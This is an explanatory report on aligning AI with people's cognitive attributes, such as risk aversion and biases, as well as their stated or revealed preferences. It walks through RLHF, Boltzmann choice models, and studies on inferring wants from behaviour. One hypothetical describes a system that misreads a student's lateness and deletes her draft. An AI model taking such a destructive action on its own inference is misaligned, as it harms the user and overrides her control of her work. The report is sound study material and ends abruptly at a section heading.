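# Whether AI Should Be Aligned with How People Decide or Only with What They Say They Prefer

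## Preferences, cognitive attributes and the question between them

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people want or value. In practice, developers mostly rely on the preferences people express. They collect instructions, ratings and choices, then train or prompt a system to satisfy them. Some researchers object that this leaves out lasting features of a person's thinking that also shape decisions, such as how much risk they will bear or how far they trust their own judgment. These features are called cognitive attributes, and the researchers want aligned systems to model them as well.

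Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate the gap with two diners, Nate and Kate. Restaurant A is new and fashionable but takes no reservations, while restaurant B is mediocre but takes them. Both diners value an evening at A more than twice as much as an evening at B, and both put the chance of a table at A at about 50 per cent. Nate tries his luck at A, while Kate books B. Their values and beliefs match, so the difference comes from their risk attitudes, meaning how each trades a higher average outcome against the chance of a bad one. An AI assistant given only their rankings and the odds would make the same plan for both and disappoint one of them.

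### How preferences enter AI systems

The simplest route is for Kate to tell the assistant. Current assistants accept requests in ordinary language, so she could ask for a table and add that she would rather not gamble on getting one.

The other main route is training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate or choose as better. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then ask people to pick between two answers to the same prompt, and use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The method suits tasks with no correct answer to check against, such as Lambert's example of a request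 for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where a reader can only say which of two attempts is better.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another. If two answers have the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, then

$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

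Suppose one goldfish poem scores 2 and the other scores 1. The formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a rater picks the first. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked the first poem and 1.31 if the rater picked the second. Over many comparisons, training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

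RLHF is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. People's preferences still have their most direct effect in RLHF, and its standard form has no term for how a particular rater decides. The reward model fits one scoring function to the comparisons from all raters, whether cautious or bold.

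Behind the scoring function stands an older idea from economics. Utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might yield, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_i p(S_i)\,u(A \mid S_i)$$

Here the $S_i$ are the possible states of the world, such as a free table or a full house. If an evening at A has a utility of 10, an evening at B has 4, and a failed attempt has 0, then trying A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while B offers a certain 4. A person who maximises expected utility tries A, as Nate does, so Kate departs from the rule. The rule depends only on the average outcome, not on the spread. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1 with a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, but almost nobody would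 treat them alike.

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually add noise to their models, because people do not maximise expected utility (EU) perfectly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the common version, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to $e^{\beta EU}$. The constant β runs from zero, for random choice, towards infinity, for flawless maximising. With β at 1 and the utilities above, Kate has a 73 per cent chance of trying A, but she books B every week. No value of β takes her chance of trying A below 50 per cent, and the model has no term for caution, so it can fit her record only by raising its estimate of how much she likes B.

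Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferentist" for an approach that combines several views: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls this approach the dominant technical paradigm, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, writes that most widely used systems rest on the assumption that matching human preferences also means matching human values.

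### Stated, revealed and deep preferences

"Preference" is ambiguous. A stated preference is what a person says they want, in an instruction, a rating or an answer to a question. A revealed preference is what the person's choices suggest they want. A deep preference is what the person would want on reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning. Clatterbuck and colleagues use the same three terms, though they tie deep preferences to a person's deep values and commitments. The closest equivalent to a deep preference in Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, is the informed preference.

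Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate how a person's preferences can conflict with the example of a reckless driver who likes to go 30 miles an hour over the limit and cut across lanes. They suggest that a self-driving car that drove this way would match his stated preferences but probably frustrate his deepest ones, which are likely to include avoiding injury. Suppose he also tells the car to speed everywhere, though his own record shows him speeding only on empty roads. If he reflected on the accident figures, he might not want the car to speed at all.

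Each of these is hard to align a system with. Doing exactly what people say they want can go badly, as in Gabriel's example of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that. Choices are a better guide in some ways, but they show what people prefer only in situations they have faced, which leaves out most emergencies, and people choose things that harm them through ignorance or addiction. Informed preferences avoid many of these mistakes, but a developer can't find them by observation alone and has to apply what Gabriel calls a "corrective lens" to the preferences people show. A fully informed and consistent person may also still want something harmful. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deep preferences are the hardest kind to elicit. Where deep preferences differ from what a user says and does, Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to impose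 constraints that the system does not learn from the user.

### What counts as a cognitive attribute

A cognitive attribute is a measurable, fairly lasting feature of how a person thinks that affects their decisions. Mainali and Weber (2025), in *Exploring Cognitive Attributes in Financial Decision-Making*, spell the idea out in five criteria:

1. Psychological research recognises the attribute as a trait that influences how people acquire information, devise options and decide.
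2. It is semi-stable. It tends to persist over time but can shift with context, experience or mental load, as tolerance for risk may after a major life event.
3. It stems from thought processes, which excludes passing emotions.
4. It affects how a person interprets situations, assesses outcomes and makes choices.
5. Researchers can measure it consistently across contexts, for example with a standard questionnaire.

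Mainali and Weber then looked for attributes that meet these criteria in one domain, finance. They searched the Scopus database for articles that mention "financial decision-making" together with a phrase such as "cognitive traits" or "individual differences", and kept all 40 results. From these they extracted 71 attributes, or 46 after removing duplicates. Checking the 46 by hand against the criteria and standardising the vocabulary reduced the list to 35. Merging synonyms left 19, which they sorted into four groups.

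| Group in Mainali and Weber | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Risk perception | Risk tolerance, risk aversion |
| Decision processing style | Self-control, conscientiousness, numeracy, cognitive reflection, domain knowledge, temporal discounting, locus of control, mental accounting, perceived ownership |
| Emotional and social influences | Confidence, optimism, regulatory focus, herding behaviour |
| Cognitive biases | Default bias, selection bias, loss aversion, conjunction fallacy |

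Temporal discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes. Cognitive reflection is the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it. Locus of control is how much people think their own actions determine what happens to them. Regulatory focus is whether a person mainly seeks gains or mainly guards against harm.

The list's total of 19 depends a good deal on choices of wording. Mainali and Weber removed impulsivity because it is the inverse of self-control and close to temporal discounting, yet they kept risk tolerance and risk aversion as separate entries, although they look like opposite ends of one scale. They removed "personality trait" as too broad and rigid but kept conscientiousness, which psychologists usually count among the five main personality traits. The list is best read as an inventory of what one literature has studied. The criteria are more useful,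 since Mainali and Weber intend them to apply to other domains.

The criteria also help to distinguish attributes from related concepts, the most important of which is values. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, describe values as drivers of individual and shared decisions that guide people across cultures. Values concern what is worth pursuing, while an attribute concerns how a person gets from values and beliefs to a choice, so Nate and Kate can share values but differ in attributes. Mainali and Weber's complaint that alignment research has attended to values and often overlooked attributes is only partly fair. McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers on value alignment published up to November 2023, and one of the six themes they found was cognitive processes, including how people use values when they decide. As they describe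 it, though, this theme concerns human decision-making in general, so Mainali and Weber may well be right that differences between individuals have often been overlooked.

Emotions fail the second and third criteria. An investor who sells in a panic may have the same tolerance for risk a month later as a month before. Age, gender and income also fail, because they are not ways of thinking, though they may correlate with how someone decides. A system that assumes a user is cautious because she is 70 is guessing an attribute from her age group instead of measuring it.

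Biases are harder to classify, because Mainali and Weber count them as attributes. "Attribute" only describes a person, while "bias" also implies that the person's thinking departs from some standard of correctness. The conjunction fallacy is clearly an error, since people who commit it judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a general one that contains it, which it cannot be. Whether other biases on the list are errors is more debatable.

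### Three hard cases

Loss aversion means giving more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1966 experiment by Williams in which subjects were indifferent between getting nothing and taking a gamble with a 0.65 probability of winning 100 and a 0.35 probability of losing 100, even though the gamble is worth 30 on average. Mainali and Weber classify loss aversion as a bias, and it clearly meets their criteria for an attribute, but it is less clear whether it is a mistake. If losing 100 really will hurt someone more than winning 100 will please them, their caution reflects something they care about. If their choice flips when someone redescribes the same final outcome as a gain, it is much harder to say what they could be caring about.

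Impatience also comes in two kinds. A person who takes a smaller sum now over a larger one later may want the money while they are young, and steady discounting like this looks like a taste. Under hyperbolic discounting, the value of a reward falls steeply over short delays, so someone prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days but, when the time comes, takes 100 today over 110 tomorrow. Gabriel lists severe discounting of this kind among the reasons people come to prefer what harms them. Both patterns would count as temporal discounting, but only the second gives a person reason to complain about their own choices.

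Risk aversion raises the sharpest doubt about the division between attributes and preferences. On one view, it is only a means of getting what a person wants. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, holds that some people think guaranteeing a moderate outcome is a better strategy than making an excellent one merely possible. On another view, a person can dislike risk for its own sake, because it makes them anxious or because gambling is not in their character. Clatterbuck and colleagues test the two views with a story in which a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a wild bet, which earns slightly more than a safe investment would have. If caution was only the client's strategy for getting money, she has lost nothing she values. If she minds the risk itself, the adviser did something she did not want, even though it made her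 money.

Some theorists would therefore treat risk aversion as part of utility. Clatterbuck and colleagues keep the two separate, partly so that they can describe what Nate and Kate have in common. That is a reasonable way to set up a model, but it does not settle which view is true of a given person. Meeting the five criteria shows that risk aversion is a cognitive attribute, but not whether the person also wants it respected.

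### Three uses of an attribute

Mainali and Weber want developers to incorporate cognitive attributes into AI models, but "incorporate" can mean several things. They hope for systems that predict people's financial decisions, reflect human reasoning, and recommend decisions that meet people's needs. A system could do any one of these without the others. This report makes its own distinction between three uses of a cognitive attribute: allowing for it when inferring what a person wants, reproducing it when acting on the person's behalf, and correcting it by removing its effect.

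A saver may put all her spare money into government bonds even though shares have a higher average return. An assistant that allows for her risk aversion will not conclude from this that she cares little about a larger pension. At this point it has only interpreted her choices and has not invested anything for her. Whether it should interpret them this way depends largely on whether it can measure her risk aversion accurately enough to distinguish it from her wishes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss attempts to build known heuristics and biases into models of human choice so that preferences can be inferred from biased behaviour. They warn that an incomplete list of heuristics and biases will produce wrong inferences.

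An assistant that reproduces the saver's aversion buys more bonds. Clatterbuck and colleagues call systems built on this principle proxy agents, and contrast them with off-the-shelf tools, whose risk attitudes developers set or tightly limit. The choice between these designs depends on what the saver has asked the assistant to do, which better measurement cannot settle. Someone who sends emails and arranges meetings in her name has a duty to act as she would, while someone she hires for results may not have that duty.

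If the assistant corrects her aversion, it buys shares or steers her towards them. Human advisers already do something similar. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that advisers tend to offer packages managed by experts rather than give clients full control over individual investments. The dispute here is over whether her caution is an error and who has the standing to call it one. If she dislikes risk for its own sake, a larger pension does not fully make up for what she loses through the correction.

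The same measurement of the same woman can therefore lead to opposite purchases. Both require the assistant to allow for her aversion, which doesn't by itself favour either. If an experiment shows that a system predicts people better once it knows their risk attitudes, that supports the first use but provides little evidence about the other two. The answers can also vary by attribute. Hardly anyone would want an assistant to copy their conjunction fallacies when it estimates the odds of a market crash, and many would be glad to have them removed. But Kate might reasonably be annoyed if her assistant cancelled her table at B and sent her to queue outside A.

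## Why words and choices do not settle what a person wants

Developers would have no need to model cognitive attributes if people's words, or failing that their choices, told an AI system enough about what they want. The main argument for modelling cognition denies that they do. It has four premises:

1. People cannot fully state what they want.
2. Their choices reveal more than their words, but every choice mixes wants with beliefs and errors.
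3. Nobody can separate the wants from the rest without a model of how the person decides.
4. An AI system can learn such a model.

If all four hold, a system that infers what people want should allow for how they decide, though not necessarily reproduce or correct it.

### What people manage to put into words

A traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may end up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. Ellis and Huang (2026) use this example in *Should I State or Should I Show?* to introduce an experiment on how much people leave out of their instructions. They chose to study which of two lotteries a person would rather have, a preference that looks fairly easy to describe.

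Ellis and Huang recruited adults in the United States online. Each subject first chose between two lotteries 13 times. The screen showed each lottery's average payment and four other statistics. Subjects then wrote instructions in their own words for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them. They could look back at their choices while they wrote, and they had to stay on the page for at least a minute. Finally, they chose in 13 new problems themselves, without knowing that the researchers would compare the agents' choices with theirs. The agents' choices could determine a subject's bonus, so vague instructions might cost the subject money. The researchers excluded six people whose instructions contained no information and 23 who had pasted text into them, leaving 267.

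For each subject, the researchers set up two agents, both running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5. One received only the subject's 13 choices and the other only the written instructions. The agent given the choices picked the same lottery as the subject in 74 per cent of the new problems, and the agent given the instructions did so in 71 per cent. The difference is statistically reliable but comes to less than half a problem in 13. An agent with no information about the subject scored 65 per cent, and the difference looks larger against that baseline, since the instructions added only six points and the choices nine.

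| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| Two choices from easy problems | 68% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the subject's choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| An economic model of risk aversion fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

Two choices worked as well as the instructions, but only when they came from harder problems or from problems designed to reveal departures from expected utility. This is presumably because nearly everyone answers the easy problems the same way.

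The trouble seems to lie more with the writers than with language. Ellis and Huang gave Claude each subject's 13 choices and the same writing task, and an agent working from Claude's text did about as well as the agent that saw the choices. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and Claude's 1,546. When Ellis and Huang repeated the study with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT's own instructions did no better than people's, at 71 per cent, but GPT reached 74 per cent when it worked from Claude's text. So it is possible to describe someone's attitude to lotteries well in writing, though most people didn't.

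It is less clear whether they couldn't write it. The subjects earned about $12 for 27 minutes, and many may have stopped when their instructions seemed good enough. The gap between the two agents was smaller for subjects who were more patient and more comfortable with AI, which Ellis and Huang think may reflect either ability or willingness. No one asked the subjects follow-up questions, as an assistant could in conversation. The experiment supports a modest version of the first premise, that people leave out a lot when they write instructions without help.

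People also can't reliably tell whether an agent would serve them better by using their choices or their instructions. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and instructions for 28 per cent, with ties for the rest. Ellis and Huang asked each subject which of the two their agent should use. Leaving out the ties, 56 per cent picked the one that served them better, which is not reliably different from chance. Most subjects had picked the one they expected to do better, so the errors came mainly from wrong expectations. Letting users decide which source an agent uses would therefore not solve much. Developers also influence how much weight each source gets when they choose a model. When choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, agents given both followed the instructions 67 per cent of the time on Claude and 49 per cent on GPT.

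These results don't yet show that a system has to model attributes. The better agent received raw choices, with no measure of the subject's risk attitude or any other trait. Ellis and Huang also fit a standard economic model to each subject's choices, with a parameter for risk aversion and an allowance for random error. Its accuracy of 75 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from the agent's 74, so modelling risk aversion explicitly worked no better than supplying the raw choices. Claude may have inferred something like a risk attitude on its own as it reasoned through the choices, but the number of correct predictions can't show whether it did.

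Some subjects made Allais-type choices, which violate expected utility theory whatever the person's utilities are. Among subjects who made none, the instruction-based and choice-based agents did equally well. Each additional such choice pattern lowered the instruction-based agent's score by about four points and the choice-based agent's by under three. People who decide in less standard ways may have more to explain, and so may lose more when an agent relies on their instructions.

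### What a choice leaves open

Participants in this experiment saw each lottery's odds on the screen. Outside the laboratory, people have to estimate the odds, which makes their choices much harder to interpret.

Suppose a woman takes $40 for certain over a 50 per cent chance of $100. Her choice could have either of two explanations. She may value money linearly, so that $100 is worth two and a half times as much to her as $40, but believe that the chance of winning is only 35 per cent. The gamble is then worth 0.35 × $100 = $35 to her, which is less than $40. Or she may know the odds and have square-root utility, so that each extra dollar matters less to her than the one before. The sure $40 then has a utility of √40 ≈ 6.3, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × √100 = 5.

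An agent that knows the true odds and chooses for her should act differently in the two cases. If she values money linearly, the gamble is worth $50 to her, so the agent should take it instead of copying her choice. If she has square-root utility, the agent should take the $40, even though the gamble pays more on average.

An observer can sometimes tell the two women apart by seeing more of their choices. The woman with the 35 per cent belief would turn down a sure $30 in favour of the gamble, while the woman with square-root utility would accept it. But if the first woman put the chance at 25 per cent, both would value the gamble at exactly $25, and no sure offer would distinguish them. The same problem arises with other gambles that offer a single prize $x$ with probability $q$. Someone with square-root utility ranks them by $q\sqrt{x}$. Squaring these values preserves their order and gives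 $q^2x$, which is what a person with linear utility would calculate if she mistook every probability $q$ for $q^2$. The two women would therefore agree on every choice between such gambles, however many an observer recorded.

A gamble with two prizes can tell the two women apart. A coin toss that pays $100 or $25 is worth about $56 to the woman with square-root utility. It is worth about $44 to the other woman if she gives the $100 a 25 per cent chance and the $25 the remaining 75 per cent. Offered a sure $50 instead, the first woman would keep the gamble and the second would take the money. An observer can tell them apart this way only by assuming that the second woman's probabilities add up to one and that there is no third explanation of her choices. Asking her what she thinks the odds are would be quicker, so words can still help even where they are a poor guide to what a person wants.

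Errors make it even harder to infer what a person wants, because it is often unclear whether a choice is an error. In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, the AI researcher Owain Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but gets a last-minute invitation to a party and goes instead. This could be a lapse of self-control or a sign that the person values living for the moment. In the first case, a helpful assistant might remind them of the promise next time, but in the second the reminder would be a nuisance.

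### Inferring wants with a model of choice

Researchers who infer wants from behaviour need some rule that connects the two. The most common is the Boltzmann choice rule, the noisy model that had no room for Kate's caution. In full, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,EU(a')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the available options and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. An observer can then run the rule backwards with Bayes' theorem. For each utility function $u$ the person might have,

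$$P(u \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(a)}$$

so a utility function gains credibility in proportion to how likely it made the choice.

Suppose an assistant considers two utility functions for the woman with the $40 and treats them as equally likely at first. One is the dollar amount $x$, and the other is $10\sqrt{x}$, which also gives $100 a utility of 100. The assistant assumes that she knows the odds, and β is 0.1. With linear utility, the sure $40 has a utility of 40 against 50 for the gamble, and she would take it 27 per cent of the time. With square-root utility, it has a utility of 63 against 50, and she would take it 79 per cent of the time. If she takes the sure $40 once, the probability that she has square-root utility rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If she takes it five times, the probability rises above 99 per cent.

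If she values money linearly and is wrong about the odds, the assistant is now almost certain of something false, and more choices of the same kind will make it more confident. The Boltzmann rule allows for random slips, which cancel out over many choices, but a mistaken belief or a bias pushes choices in the same direction every time. As with Kate, an assistant using the rule can only attribute that pattern to what the person wants.

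Language models trained on human ratings face a version of the same problem. With two options and β set to 1, the Boltzmann rule is the Bradley–Terry formula, with scores in place of expected utilities. If raters skim long answers and judge them by their opening lines, the reward model will learn that a good opening is what people want. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a research workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues ask what human feedback measures. They point out that psychologists have documented systematic distortions in comparative judgment for decades, but researchers have rarely applied this work to judgments of open-ended text.

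So the third premise looks sound. Any inference from choices to wants relies on some model of how people choose, and using the standard model means assuming that people's mistakes are random.

### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a system can't learn both what a person wants and how they decide from their behaviour without making assumptions about how people decide.

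Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair, a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives how much she values each action in each situation. The planner, which contains all her rationality, biases and limitations, turns a reward function into a policy, a list of what she would do in every situation. A pair explains her behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is her actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows all of $\pi$, so the difficulty is not a lack of data.

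Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function $R$ and policy $\pi$, there is a planner that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. An observer who relies on behaviour alone therefore can't rule out anything about what the person wants.

Nobody would take such a planner seriously, and scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this remedy fails here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By that measure, several absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person wants nothing and her planner just outputs $\pi$. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for each action she takes and 0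 for every other.

The proof compares program lengths. Any program for a correct explanation can also produce the policy by applying its planner to its reward function. A few more lines of code can then turn the policy into either absurd explanation. So the absurd explanations are at most slightly longer than the shortest correct one. The proof holds only for a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the program for any explanation could be a single letter.

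Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from its reversed twin. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative, so that $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

A model of what a person wants and how they pursue it can be reversed to describe someone who wants the opposite of everything in the original and is exactly wrong about how to get it. The reversed model predicts the same behaviour in every situation, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

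All of the following accounts fit the woman who took the $40:

| What she wants | How she decides | What an agent should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Money, with square-root utility | Picks the best option at the true odds | Take the $40 |
| Money, with linear utility | Picks the best option but thinks the chance is 35% | Gamble |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the $40 whatever she wants | Either |
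| To do whatever she in fact does | Picks the best option | Take the $40 |
| As little money as possible | Picks the worst option by her own standards | Gamble, and give away any winnings |

Part of the case against simplicity rests on Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that a sensible account of a real person would be much more complex than the absurd ones. Their reasons are plausible. A sensible account would have to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. The result about the reversed twin doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is damaging by itself because a system that acted on the twin would work against everything the person cares about.

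Yet people work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't derive these assumptions from behaviour and has to start with them. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confident manner that he holds the better cards. The call fits both explanations, but how she reached her estimate of Bob's hand would distinguish them.

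The example shows why measures of how people think are attractive: they add evidence about how people get from wants to choices. But the theorem still applies, because a policy covers everything a person does, including how she fills in a questionnaire about risk or reports what she thinks the odds are. To learn anything from her answers, an observer has to make the very reasonable assumption that she mostly understands the questions and answers them sincerely.

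### What it takes to learn the model

The theorem does not establish how much a system has to assume, and researchers have tried several answers. One is to build particular biases into the model of choice. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) used Bayesian inference to simultaneously identify a person's preferences and planning biases, such as hyperbolic discounting.

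*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) simulated hyperbolic discounters who had to cross a grid to reach a large reward, with a smaller one along the way. A naive discounter, who did not foresee the temptation, stopped at the small reward and stayed there. A sophisticated one took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid it. An observer who could explain mistakes only as random error would find it hard to conclude that both wanted the large reward. If the observer's model includes hyperbolic discounting, wanting the large reward explains both routes, and the detour becomes good evidence of that preference.

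This approach depends on choosing the right bias. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. She probably underestimated the work. A system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

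Shah and colleagues therefore tried to have a system learn the planner instead. They simulated demonstrators with several biases, including short-sightedness, overconfidence and hyperbolic discounting, on 14-by-14 grids. A neural network learned how a demonstrator turned rewards into actions, and the researchers then used the network to infer the rewards from the actions. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward an agent would collect if it planned for the inferred rewards.

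Assuming perfect rationality gave 67 per cent on average, and assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 80. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards gave about 90 per cent. Learning it without any known rewards gave about 86 per cent, provided the network started out imitating a perfectly rational planner. But the networks planned imprecisely, which lowered the results considerably. For a perfectly rational demonstrator, an exact planning method reached 98 per cent and the learned planner only 87. Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. They used 2019 networks, so the loss from planning with one may have changed since.

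When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on rational behaviour, the inferred rewards were worthless, at between −4 and 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet one of these versions predicted 72 per cent of a perfectly rational demonstrator's actions on new grids, against 64 per cent for the version with that training. These accuracy figures are rough, because a square often has several equally good moves. Still, the system that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, which is broadly what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem suggests. This is also a reason for caution about Ellis and Huang's experiment, which measures only how well an agent predicts choices.

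Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked a different question: how much could a system learn about someone's wants if it already had the right model of their biases? They began with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation $s$ for a rational planner:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

The planner picks the action $a$ with the highest expected sum of immediate reward $r$ and later value, where later value is discounted by γ. Each kind of irrationality comes from changing a different part of the equation. Replacing the maximum with the Boltzmann rule makes the planner's choices noisy, distorting the probabilities $P$ makes it optimistic or pessimistic, transforming the rewards makes it loss-averse, and lowering γ makes it short-sighted.

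Chan and colleagues expected biased behaviour to be less informative than rational behaviour, but it was often more so. In one of their examples, a driver is about to merge into another lane. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, so an observer cannot tell whether she does. A short-sighted driver swings off the road to overtake if she likes speed enough, and otherwise merges normally. With four possible reward functions to choose from, an observer gave the true one a probability of roughly 50 per cent after watching the most short-sighted driver, but 25 per cent, no better than a guess, after watching the most far-sighted one.

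Random error can help for a similar reason, because how often a person errs shows how strong her preference is. If she never erred, she would always pick the option she prefers, whether she preferred it slightly or strongly. If she chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, she picks the better option 55 per cent of the time when the utility difference is 0.2 and 95 per cent of the time when it is 3.

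All this depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues analysed biased behaviour with the ordinary Boltzmann rule, the results were sometimes worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But they found that the model did not have to be exact. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality, and so did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use rough measurements of attributes. However, loss aversion was the only bias in their main test that never made behaviour more informative than rational behaviour, so the benefit may not extend to attitudes to risk.

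Each of these replies adds an assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary: a list of likely biases, a starting point near rationality, some tasks where what people want is known, or the correct model itself. The replies therefore don't refute them. The fourth premise holds in a weaker form, which is that a system can learn how people decide if its developers first tell it something about what people want or how sensible they are.

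Even this weaker claim rests on simulations. Chan and colleagues explain that they used simulated people because nobody has independent access to what real people want, so they would have nothing to check their inferences against. Researchers can test whether a model predicts a real person's next choice, but they must use judgment to decide whether it has found the wants behind that choice, if there are definite wants to find.

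### What language models expect of people

Large language models might have learned the missing assumptions from the vast amounts of text in which people explain themselves and one another. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024 by having them predict what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles.

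When the models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would nearly always take the gamble with the higher average payout. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, where 1 is perfect agreement, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. More capable models generally followed the rule more closely. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions matched neither the rule nor people's choices very well, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities entirely. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what the human participants had done.

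The researchers then tested the opposite inference, from choices to wants. Volunteers in an earlier experiment had ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Giving up two other sweets to get it, for example, is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with the volunteers' at 0.97, and both were close to the ranking that Bayes' theorem gives for choosers who follow the Boltzmann rule. So people, like the models, treat others as more rational than they are. This may be why the models' accounts of human behaviour sound convincing even when their predictions are poor.

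Newer models may still assume that people maximise expected gains. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models consistently do so in their own choices unless instructed otherwise. This does not show that they expect the same of people, but the models in Liu and colleagues' tests gave similar answers whether they were predicting a person's choice or choosing in the person's place. However, Ellis and Huang's results suggest that a recent model can adapt to an individual. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 65 to 74 per cent when it was given a subject's choices, matching a model built to measure risk aversion.

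Liu and colleagues suggest that developers treat matching people's expectations and matching their behaviour as separate goals, and train a separate model for each. People may well want advice that is more rational than their own decisions. But an assistant trying to work out what someone wants needs an accurate picture of how that person decides, including their mistakes. If it assumes the woman who took the $40 judged the odds correctly, it will attribute her choice to caution and keep turning down gambles she would have wanted to take.

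## Risk attitude

A person is risk-averse about money if they prefer a guaranteed sum to a gamble that pays the same amount on average. A 50% chance of winning $100 pays $50 on average. If the woman who took a guaranteed $40 over this gamble did so out of caution, she gave up $10 of average winnings for certainty. A risk-neutral person considers only the average, so they would choose the gamble over the $40. A risk-seeking person would choose it even over a guaranteed sum slightly above $50.

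Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the odds. Someone may bet on drawing a red ball from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls, but refuse the same bet on a bag with an unknown mix. A person who misjudges probabilities has a false belief, and learning the true odds may change their choice. Kate, the diner who always books the mediocre restaurant, could have any of these reasons. Suppose the fashionable restaurant announced that half of those who turn up get a table. Kate might now go if she had disliked not knowing the odds, or if she had thought them much worse. If she is risk-averse, she will still book the mediocre one.

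Clatterbuck and colleagues also distinguish people who ignore very unlikely outcomes altogether, but they focus on risk aversion, meaning caring more about avoiding a gamble's worst outcomes than about getting its best.

### The Allais choices

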